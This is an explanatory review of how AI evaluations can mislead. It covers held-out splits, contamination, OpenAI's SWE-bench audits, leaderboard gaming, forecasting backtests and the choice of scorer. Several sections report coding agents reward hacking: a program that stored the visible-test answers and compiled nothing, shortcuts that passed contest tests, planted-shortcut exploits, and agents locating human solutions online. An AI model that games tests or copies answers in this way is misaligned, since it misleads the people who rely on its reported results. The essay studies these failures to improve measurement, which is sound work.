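A good ensemble score therefore doesn't guarantee that the individual forecasts are realistic. Subich and colleagues show the same with an ensemble of 29 separately trained models, which was well calibrated even though each forecast was too smooth. Lang and colleagues compared learned models only with one another, so their results provide little evidence about whether the newest ensembles outperform physics-based ones. They also didn't test the models on record events.

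### Which gains survived

GraphCast's lead is best supported for large-scale weather several kilometres up, where it held under a score that penalises damping and on a year after the training data ended. Near the surface, the lead held after recalibration but not in a test of the raw fields, so it is real for users who can correct the forecasts but doubtful for others. The original model's advantage did not extend to storm intensity. Changing the training loss fixed much of that weakness for ordinary cyclone seasons, but the FourCastNet experiment suggests that storms stronger than any in the training data need a different solution.

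The learned models have not replaced the physics-based systems that helped train them. In *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) observe that most of these models still depend on conventional systems for their training data and starting conditions, and that their scores are starting to improve more slowly.

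## Which tasks must be held out, and when does a held-out set stop being a fair test?

The weather of 2018 to 2021 was a fair test of the first GraphCast model, but not of the operational version, which was later trained on those years. Whether a test set counts as held out depends on the model and the people who built it. Developers also have to decide what to hold out, and their choice limits what a good score can show.

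### What each kind of split can show

| Split | What stays out of training | What a good score supports | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Examples picked by lot | The model handles more examples from the same pool | Near-copies on both sides |
| By group or source | All examples from certain patients, authors or software projects | It handles new groups of the same kind | Material that the groups share |
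| By time | Everything after a date | It handles later cases | Later retraining, or a changing world |
| By family of task | A whole type of task | It transfers to a type it has not practised | Close relatives of that type in training |
| Unanswered questions | Answers that do not exist yet | It can forecast | Too few questions, or related ones |

A random split works well when the examples are independent. It works badly for weather, because today's map looks much like yesterday's. If a developer holds out one day in five at random, 96% of the test days will have the day before or the day after in the training set. A model that had only stored its training maps could do well by returning a neighbouring one. Splitting the data into blocks of time avoids this, provided each block is longer than the time over which the weather stays correlated. Aitken and colleagues suggest measuring that time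 before choosing the blocks.

Coding tasks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies have widely used to compare coding models. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that all 500 come from 12 open-source Python projects. Nearly half come from the web framework Django, and over 80% come from just five projects. If a developer trained a model on a random half of these tasks and tested it on the rest, the model could learn Django's layout and conventions in training and use them in the test. To find out how the model handles an unfamiliar codebase, the developer would have to hold out whole projects.

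Splitting by place can also fail. Suppose a company takes a weather model trained on global data up to 2020, adjusts it with rain gauge readings from India, and tests it on Kenya from 2010 to 2020. The company never used Kenyan rain gauge readings, but the global maps in the original training data included Kenya on the test days. Deleting Kenya from the maps would help only partly, since much of its weather can be inferred from the winds and pressure around it. Aitken and colleagues accept only the years after training, or forecasts issued in real time, as fully out of sample.

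Holding out a family of tasks is the most demanding of these ways to split past data, and it is hard to do cleanly. In the FourCastNet experiment, removing strong cyclones from a single ocean basin was not enough, because similar storms elsewhere seem to have prepared the model for them. For language models, separating held-out tasks from training tasks is harder, because nobody can easily list every kind of task in a large collection of web text.

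### Contamination and how to test for it

Language models train on text from much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks, the sources of their questions, and discussions of the answers, so a developer can contaminate a test without intending to. A few methods can help detect contamination, but none is conclusive alone.

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a test task is to ask it for details it could not know otherwise. If it can recite them, it has almost certainly seen the task. If it can't, it may still have seen the task, since training on a problem can help a model solve it without enabling the model to recite the text.

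Researchers can also write a new version of the benchmark, using the same procedure but new material, and compare the scores. A lower score on the new version could mean that the models were trained on the original, or that the new tasks are harder. Comparing several models helps to separate these explanations, because harder tasks should lower every model's score, while contamination should cause a drop mainly for the models trained on the original.

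Researchers can similarly compare a model's results on tasks published before its training data ended with its results on tasks published afterwards. Here too, the later tasks may differ in difficulty. Brand and Denain mention a test of this kind on SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark, where a model did better on issues from after its cut-off date. This is the opposite of what contamination would cause, but they caution that these later issues were few and may have been easier.

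### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Each SWE-bench task starts from a real bug report or request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen, some to check that the change solves the problem and others to check that it breaks nothing else. OpenAI made the Verified version in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks and keeping 500.

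In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and models' exposure to the benchmark during training.

#### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

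- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the task description did not mention. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared only in the hidden tests, so a correct solution with another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
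- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard tasks that OpenAI selected for its audit. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362. If a model without inside knowledge could pass none of the 82, it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They inspected 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and judged 14 invalid. They considered their criteria strict, so OpenAI's reviewers, who reported a larger figure, really do disagree with them about how many tasks are sound.

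#### Signs of training exposure

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). But OpenAI does not show that memory explains all 31.

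OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 knew the answers and had 15 turns to try different approaches. A second model judged how much task-specific information the replies contained, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one Django task, including the line numbers of the change, when given little more than the task's ID.

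This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model recalled or how many points the exposure added, so nobody can correct the published scores for it.

#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Under the same questioning, models had shown fewer and milder signs of exposure to it, and none had reproduced a complete fix. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

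A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these by running the tests and reading the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

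Besides overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions, the reviewers found tests that checked too little, so an unfinished solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. This fault raises scores, unlike overly strict tests, which lower them.

The two kinds don't simply cancel out. A pass rate of 80.3% means 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes must be on broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, at least 56 must be. Some of those solutions may be good, but the broken tests can't establish that. The audit covered faulty tasks and did not remeasure exposure. It closely reviewed only the tasks the filter had picked out, so it may have missed faults in the rest.

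OpenAI conducted both audits. It also curated SWE-bench Verified, and its models compete on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people read the scores. Outsiders can use the published examples to check individual faults, but not the totals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Even if a test is sound, a project's maintainers might reject code that passes it, but that is a question about the scorer.

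### How repeated use wears out a test

A test set can lose its value even if no model ever trains on it. Suppose a team makes k versions of a model that are all equally good, tries them on the same n tasks, and reports the best score. If σ is the standard deviation of the result on one task, the best score will exceed the true one by roughly

σ √(2 ln k / n)

For a true pass rate of 50%, σ is 0.5. The table gives the expected gain in percentage points, assuming the versions' errors are independent. The formula slightly overestimates the gain for numbers this small. For 100 versions and 500 tasks, it gives 6.8 points, while the more exact figure is 5.6.

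| Versions tried | 100 tasks | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

None of these gains would appear on new tasks. Trying a hundred times as many versions only about doubles the error, while using four times as many tasks halves it.

The damage can be much worse when people use earlier scores to design later submissions. If someone submits 500 lists of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, reverses every list that scores below half, and then answers each question by majority vote among the lists, the final list should get about 79% right, even if they know nothing about the subject. Picking the best of the 500 random lists would have given only about 57%. The vote does better because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and the vote combines that information.

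#### Two ways to limit the damage

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the held-out data only through a program. For each query, such as a model's accuracy, the program compares the averages on the training and held-out data. If they are close, it confirms only that they are close. If they differ by too much, it returns an average with random noise added.

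The number of queries the Thresholdout algorithm can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. The guarantee requires every example to be an independent draw from the same population. It does not protect against contamination or a change in the kind of task.

Dwork and colleagues argue that an analyst who learns little about a test set can't fit it closely. Ten yes-or-no replies about the test set can form at most 1,024 sequences. So if an analysis chosen in advance has one chance in a million of misleading the analyst, an analysis chosen after seeing ten such replies has at most 1,024 chances in a million, or about 0.1%.

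In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied this to competitions such as those on Kaggle, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. Their method shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the previous best again. A team would therefore learn nothing from most of the random lists above.

They prove that the error in the best score is, with high probability, at most of the order of

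(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n test examples, however cleverly the team uses the feedback. With the ordinary method of reporting every score, the error can grow with √k. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even if the team fixes all its models in advance.

The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, and it is weak for small test sets. With 500 submissions and 500 test examples, the expression above comes to 29 percentage points, before multiplying by any constant. With 100,000 examples, it comes to about 6 points. These are worst cases. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's own.

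### Why ordinary use does less harm than the theory allows

Researchers reused some image benchmarks for years, apparently without inflating the scores as badly as this reasoning predicts. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues tested for inflation by building new test sets for two of the best-known benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original collection procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the models kept their order, and those with higher scores on the old test had proportionally higher scores on the new one. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) explain in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that differences between the old and new images account for most of the drop. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little severe overfitting.

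One explanation is that models trained for the same benchmark make similar mistakes. If the scores of the 100 equal versions in the table had a correlation of 0.9, the expected gain on 500 tasks would fall from 5.6 points to 1.8. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best, so they behave somewhat as if they were using the Ladder.

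Fregonara and colleagues deliberately broke the rule against choosing a model by its test score, to measure the effect. They trained 36,000 small models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then picked one model by its validation score and another by its test score, and compared their test scores.

On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test set gained nothing in 48.3% of runs, nearly always because it picked the same model as tuning without the test set. On MRPC, a much smaller paraphrase-recognition benchmark, the figure was only 12.9%. The average gain was real on every benchmark, but for 20 of the 24 combinations of model type and benchmark in the main results, it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set.

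Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set, as long as they report it openly. Their case for openness is strong, since they list several widely used implementations that already choose models on the data they report. Their comparison of the gain from tuning with ordinary random variation is less reassuring, because random variation averages out over repeated runs, while tuning always raises the score. The result comes from searches over 30 settings, with one repeat at 100. It shows that a ranking can stay fair when everyone tunes modestly, but not that the scores are accurate or that heavier searches are harmless.

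### Leaderboards for language models

Commercial leaderboards give companies more reason to search hard for a high score. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private versions and published only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

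Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to see how much luck could affect the score, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed several of the findings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores did not really differ. But a company that publishes the higher of two scores still gains from the difference, even if the difference is due to chance. LMArena also maintains that any provider could test private versions, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

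The more important disagreement is over the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues arbitrarily chose the spread between versions, and that the result depends on it. LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

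A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could produce a figure of about that size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high. The confidence intervals for the identical copies were wider, corresponding to a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high. If the versions really differ, choosing the best one raises the score further, but that extra gain reflects a better model, at least by the voters' standard.

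New votes after release gradually dilute the lucky votes. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena therefore planned to mark its model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. This deals with luck but not with models that have adapted to Arena voters' preferences. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its scores on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that a language model judges the ArenaHard answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

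#### Many scores wear out a test faster

Many leaderboards now report separate scores for mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this weakens the protection the Ladder offers. Each record reveals something about the hidden answers. Few submissions set a record when there is one overall score, but many more do when there are ten scores and users weight them differently, because a submission then only has to be the best under one user's weighting.

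For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a large enough multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k in the worst case. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

They demonstrated the problem by running an attack on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. They chose two models with different strengths and made thousands of random "routers", each of which sends each question to one of the two models. After seeing the leaderboard's feedback, they combined the promising routers by majority vote, much as in the random-answer example. They then tested the combined router on questions that the leaderboard had not used.

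When the leaderboard showed only new records in overall score, the final router came first on the used questions but not on the new ones in 0.8% to 76% of trials, depending on the benchmark. When it showed the task-by-task results of any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task, that share was 88% to 100%. The final router never came first on the new questions.

The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than an honest developer would normally make by hand. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same damage. An automated search that tries thousands of variants and reads every task score would resemble their attack more than it would resemble the habits of the researchers Recht and Roelofs studied.

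### When the future is the test set

A model cannot memorise outcomes that occur after it is trained. Bonavita and Geer could therefore test GraphCast on weather from 2024 and 2025 without worrying that this weather was in its training data. Language models that estimate the probability of election results, court rulings or price changes can be tested in the same way.

In a live question set, the organisers publish questions with a closing date and a rule for deciding each answer. Every system submits its probabilities before that date. The organisers store them and score them once the outcomes are known, using a measure such as the Brier score. New questions replace the old ones, so developers can study past rounds without making the next round a less fair test.

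The stored forecasts have to be trustworthy. Aitken and colleagues recommend that weather forecasters register each forecast publicly when they issue it. A company that wants to keep its forecasts private can deposit them with a third party or publish a hash, a short code computed from the forecast that later proves nobody has altered it. They also recommend scoring every forecast on a regular schedule, which would expose a group that correctly predicted the last three major floods but had predicted ten in total.

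#### How backtests leak

Waiting for outcomes takes months, so developers often run a backtest instead, asking a model to predict events that have already happened. The answers can leak to the model in several ways.

- The model may have trained on it. A stated cut-off date is not a full defence if later stages of training used newer text.
- A search tool may return it. An article first published before the event may have a later correction, or a sidebar linking to newer headlines.
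- The question itself may give it away. If someone writes questions from today's news and backdates them, asking whether a little-known minister will resign in May is a strong hint that the minister did.
- The choice of questions may do so too. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen by 2030. If it has already resolved in 2026, the answer is almost certainly yes, because a no would normally have to wait until the deadline.

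Even a small leak can look like a modest improvement in forecasting. If a system's Brier score would be 0.20 without leaked answers, knowing the answers to one question in ten lowers its average to 0.18.

#### Models trained on a forecasting score

Developers can also train a language model on resolved questions, with the Brier score as the training objective. If its score then improves on questions that resolve after training, the improvement can't come from memorised answers. Exaggerating its probabilities won't help either, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

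The model may still have improved only because training corrected its overconfidence. A useful comparison is the original model with its probabilities recalibrated on an earlier set of questions. If the trained model beats the recalibrated original on later questions, it has probably become better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Such comparisons need many questions. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one system assigns it 0.7 while another assigns it 0.6. The first has an expected advantage of 0.01 in Brier score, but on each question it either gains 0.07 or loses 0.13. It would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. Related questions provide less evidence, because fifty questions about the same election may depend on a single surprise.

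## Who or what should score the answers?

The outcome of a forecasting question shows how good each forecast was, but most of the work people give to AI models has no such outcome. Someone or something has to decide whether a program is well written, or whether an essay reads like a schoolchild's. If the scorer used in training makes that decision, testing on new tasks alone can't reveal the scorer's mistakes.

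A second scorer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two scorers each pass 10% of bad answers. A model trained against the first will drift towards the bad answers that the first one passes. The second scorer will still reject about 90% of those answers if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, but none of them if it makes the same mistakes. A developer can't tell which case applies from the scorers' accuracy, because it is the same in both.

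| Scorer | What it can miss | Mistakes it may share with the training scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Anything nobody wrote a test for, such as readability | The same gaps in coverage, if both sets of tests have one source |
| A different judge model | Facts it can't check, and faults outside its instructions | Preferences learned from similar data, such as a liking for polished answers |
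| An exact checker | Anything outside its formal rule | The rule itself, if training used the same one |
| Human experts | Faults that take longer to find than the review lasts | Trust in a confident tone, if the training scorer learned from human ratings |
| Real outcomes | Effects that are slow, rare or hard to trace to one answer | Few, unless training rewarded the same outcomes |
| An outside body | Whatever its chosen scorer misses | All of them, if it runs the developer's own tests |

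### Hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a program's score overstates its quality when the program's author can see the tests. In each of its 30 tasks, a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) must build a whole system from a written specification. The systems range in size from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000.

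Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests while it works, and each of these checks one feature. The hidden tests combine the same features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may ask for all three in one query. The specification says that users will combine features, and a reference program passes both sets, so the hidden tests add no new requirements. If s_visible and s_hidden are the pass rates of the same program, the gap is

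Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

The agent's weights don't change during this process, but the agent keeps revising its code to raise the visible score, so that score acts as a training objective. Both sets of tests score the same program on the same task, so the gap comes from the change of scorer.

Nearly every agent came close to full marks on the visible tests, so those tests were of little use for telling which agent was better. The hidden scores differed widely, and less capable models did worse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores under all three search procedures that Zhao and colleagues tried. Gaps were larger for larger systems, with the 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

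Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Tests that combine features are harder, so a genuine but imperfect program will also do worse on them. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test of three together passes about 86% of the time. One genuine compiler in their experiments passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The researchers read the code and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately, with no shared structure. One database program of this kind passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

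Even rare exploits matter, because a search for the highest visible score will favour them. An early step of a longer run produced the genuine compiler, but the search later chose a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. That program scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones.

Hidden tests reveal less when they are too much like the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) took 154 hard programming-contest problems and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. In three cases, Claude Code passed all the visible and hidden tests with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. The original tests covered the possible inputs poorly, so the hidden sample did too. SpecBench is less prone to this problem because its hidden tests are of a different kind.

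A failed hidden test is a good reason to read the code, but it doesn't prove cheating. In Gabor and colleagues' experiments with three commercial agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Four of these were legitimate attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

### Human experts

Code can pass every test and still be code that nobody wants to maintain. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Those three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

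The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them and failed 31. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. Maintainers evidently disagree with earlier decisions often, so some of their rejections of AI-written changes must reflect the same inconsistency. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

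After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points lower than the automated tests' scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that pass the tests.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, and it used the 31 failed changes to check this. These changes covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one task.

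The reported margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% itself. That figure is based on only 47 human changes, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%. Using the ends of that interval instead would put the average difference at about 18 or 30 points, so there is still a difference, but its exact size is uncertain.

The choice of scorer also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, about the same as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63). But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which includes avoiding wordy code and following project conventions. Other rejected changes broke different parts of the project or failed to fix the reported problem, and better tests could catch those faults.

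#### What the maintainers' verdicts leave open

The comparison with human changes is unequal because human developers usually revise their work after comments from reviewers, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

The reviews also differed from ordinary ones. The reviewers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, the issues were old, and some of the human changes may have been familiar to them. METR asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

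It is also unclear whether the difference is growing. Scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference in growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study from August 2025, had similar results. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. They estimated that those four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work. The original maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

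The August tasks were much larger, with human solutions changing more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March study. The reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault, but that alone does not explain the harsher result, because all 15 submissions had at least three kinds of fault. The March study improved on this design by using real maintainers, hiding who wrote the code, adding a human baseline and testing more models. Both studies found that tests overstate how much code is ready to use, but their figures can't show a trend because the tasks and rules differ.

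### A different judge model

Expert review is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model to judge the answers. This approach had very different outcomes in two studies from 2026.

*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to turn a LinkedIn member's profile into a short job-search query. A good query keeps the person's transferable qualifications and leaves out details such as an employer's name. During training, a Qwen model scored the queries on five criteria. A larger Llama model, which took no part in training, scored queries on the same five criteria and a sixth, which penalised overly general queries and unjustified refusals to suggest a role. The test profiles came from different countries than the training profiles.

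The table shows the gain over the starting model for several reinforcement learning methods.

| Training method | Gain under the training judge | Gain under the unused judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a rule against copying | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| RLOO | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| PPO | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GRPO alone | 0.09 | −0.04 |

In the first row, the gain is 2.4 times as large under the training judge as under the unused judge, so more than half of the apparent gain is the gap between the two scorers. In the last row, scores improve under the training judge and decline slightly under the unused judge, though the decline is barely larger than the 0.03 that Liu and colleagues treat as a tie.

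The factor of 2.4 is partly due to the judges' different average scores before training, which were 0.595 for the unused judge and 0.282 for the training judge. If both scales end at 1, the first method achieved 27% of the possible improvement under the unused judge and 37% under the training judge. By this measure, the training judge overstates the gain by a factor of only about 1.4. Liu and colleagues also changed the criteria and the model family together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

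In the other study, nearly the whole gain remained when other graders scored the essays. In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) trained a model to write essays like those of students at a given level, which could help developers test tutoring software. The reward depended on how closely an automated grader's scores matched the target scores. Reinforcement learning raised this agreement by 0.144, from 0.474 to 0.618, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two graders that had not been used for the reward showed gains of 0.119 and 0.146, although the researchers ran this check on only one of their five divisions of the data.

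However, all three graders were trained on the same collection of student essays, and one of the unused graders had the same design as the training grader. Counting the mistakes in the essays revealed a problem that the graders' scores did not. Real essays by weak students had 1.04 grammatical errors per 100 words, while the model's imitations had 0.16 before reinforcement learning and 0.00 afterwards. Spelling errors also fell further below the real rate, although vocabulary and sentence structure became more realistic. Testing tutoring software on these essays would not show how it handles weak students' grammatical mistakes. Do and colleagues acknowledge that automated grading can't replace human judgement of whether the essays seem authentic.

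#### How much do judge models have in common?

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether news summaries were supported by their source articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. The models matched the human labels about 70% to 74% of the time.

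If two judges were each right 72% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on a yes-or-no question about 60% of the time. To agree 89% of the time, both must be wrong on about 22% of the summaries. Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the human labels, since the raters disagreed so often. But a second judge's agreement is weak evidence when it would probably have agreed with the first even if the first were wrong.

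Judges may also favour models related to them. In the experiment with the Qwen and Llama scorers, Wang and colleagues found that, compared with the gold reward, reward models overrated answers from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations more than answers from other families. This bias could change the result of a close comparison between two companies' models.

The favouritism did not make the scorer easier to exploit. About the same share of a model's apparent gain was real whether it was trained against a scorer from its own family or an unrelated one. The amount of data used to train the scorer mattered more. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 answers, the share of the gain that the gold models did not confirm fell from 42% with 5,000 training comparisons to 17% with 80,000. All the scorers were trained on the same mixture of the three families' answers, so the experiment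 doesn't cover a scorer trained mostly on one family's answers.

#### Judges that look for cheating

Judge models can also read the work and look for cheating. On contest problems with sound tests, Gabor and colleagues' GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and hidden tests added little to what it found. But there were only 12 known cases across all the problems. The researchers only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged, so they may have missed some cheating. They also expect cheating to be harder to spot in larger programs.

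A judge's prior knowledge affects what its verdict can prove. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents three kinds of data-modelling task, each with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one kind, the training data and the public test set contained records from the same sources, so an agent could look up part of each answer. Two judge models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. On the tasks scored by accuracy, the typical drop from the public to the hidden set was 25 points for those runs and half a point for the others.

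The judges had seen the hidden scores before deciding, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks. Prasad and colleagues call it a "coherence check rather than independent validation." A judge from a third model family, GLM-5.2, reached a similar figure of 59.5%, and neither original judge was significantly more lenient towards its own family. Shared evidence could also explain some of this agreement. A stronger test would withhold the hidden scores from one judge and check whether the runs it flagged still had the largest drops.

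### Exact checkers and real outcomes

An exact checker doesn't score answers higher for being long or polished, but the program that scored explanations of access rules did not measure whether a person would understand them. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement is the theorem the mathematician intended. Using the same exact rule for training and testing is safe only if the rule covers everything the developer wants.

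Real outcomes reflect much more than benchmark scores do. In an experiment published in 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer to finish their work when they used AI tools. At that time, leading models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. The benchmark doesn't count the time developers spend reading, correcting and sometimes discarding the model's code.

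METR thinks the difference between test results and maintainers' verdicts makes this slowdown slightly less surprising. That difference doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because the experiment measured people working with AI tools and the benchmark measures agents working alone. The result also depends on how well those developers knew their projects and how they used the tools. Outcome studies also take time, so developers may be using newer models when the results appear.

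### Outside bodies and their rules

An outside organisation has less reason to overstate a model's ability than the company that sells it, but if it runs the developer's own tests, its scores will contain the same mistakes. The AI solutions in METR's March study came from test runs by Epoch AI. Epoch is independent of the model developers, but it had scored the solutions with the benchmark's ordinary tests. The study's new information came from using a different scorer.

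An outside body also has to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. In its August study, METR found that the agent had sometimes located the human solution online, and it excluded those runs. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts pass, and in 10 of these the agent found the answer online. The success rate is 50% if the 10 count as passes, 40% if they count as failures, and 44% (40 out of 90) if they are excluded. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent could not have solved those tasks honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have.

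The definition of cheating can matter even more. Gabor and colleagues' judge classified 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking under a strict definition, which covers acts such as storing test answers. The rate rose to 25.3% when they included shortcuts that worked for only some inputs, so a company and a critic could quote very different rates for the same model and both be accurate.

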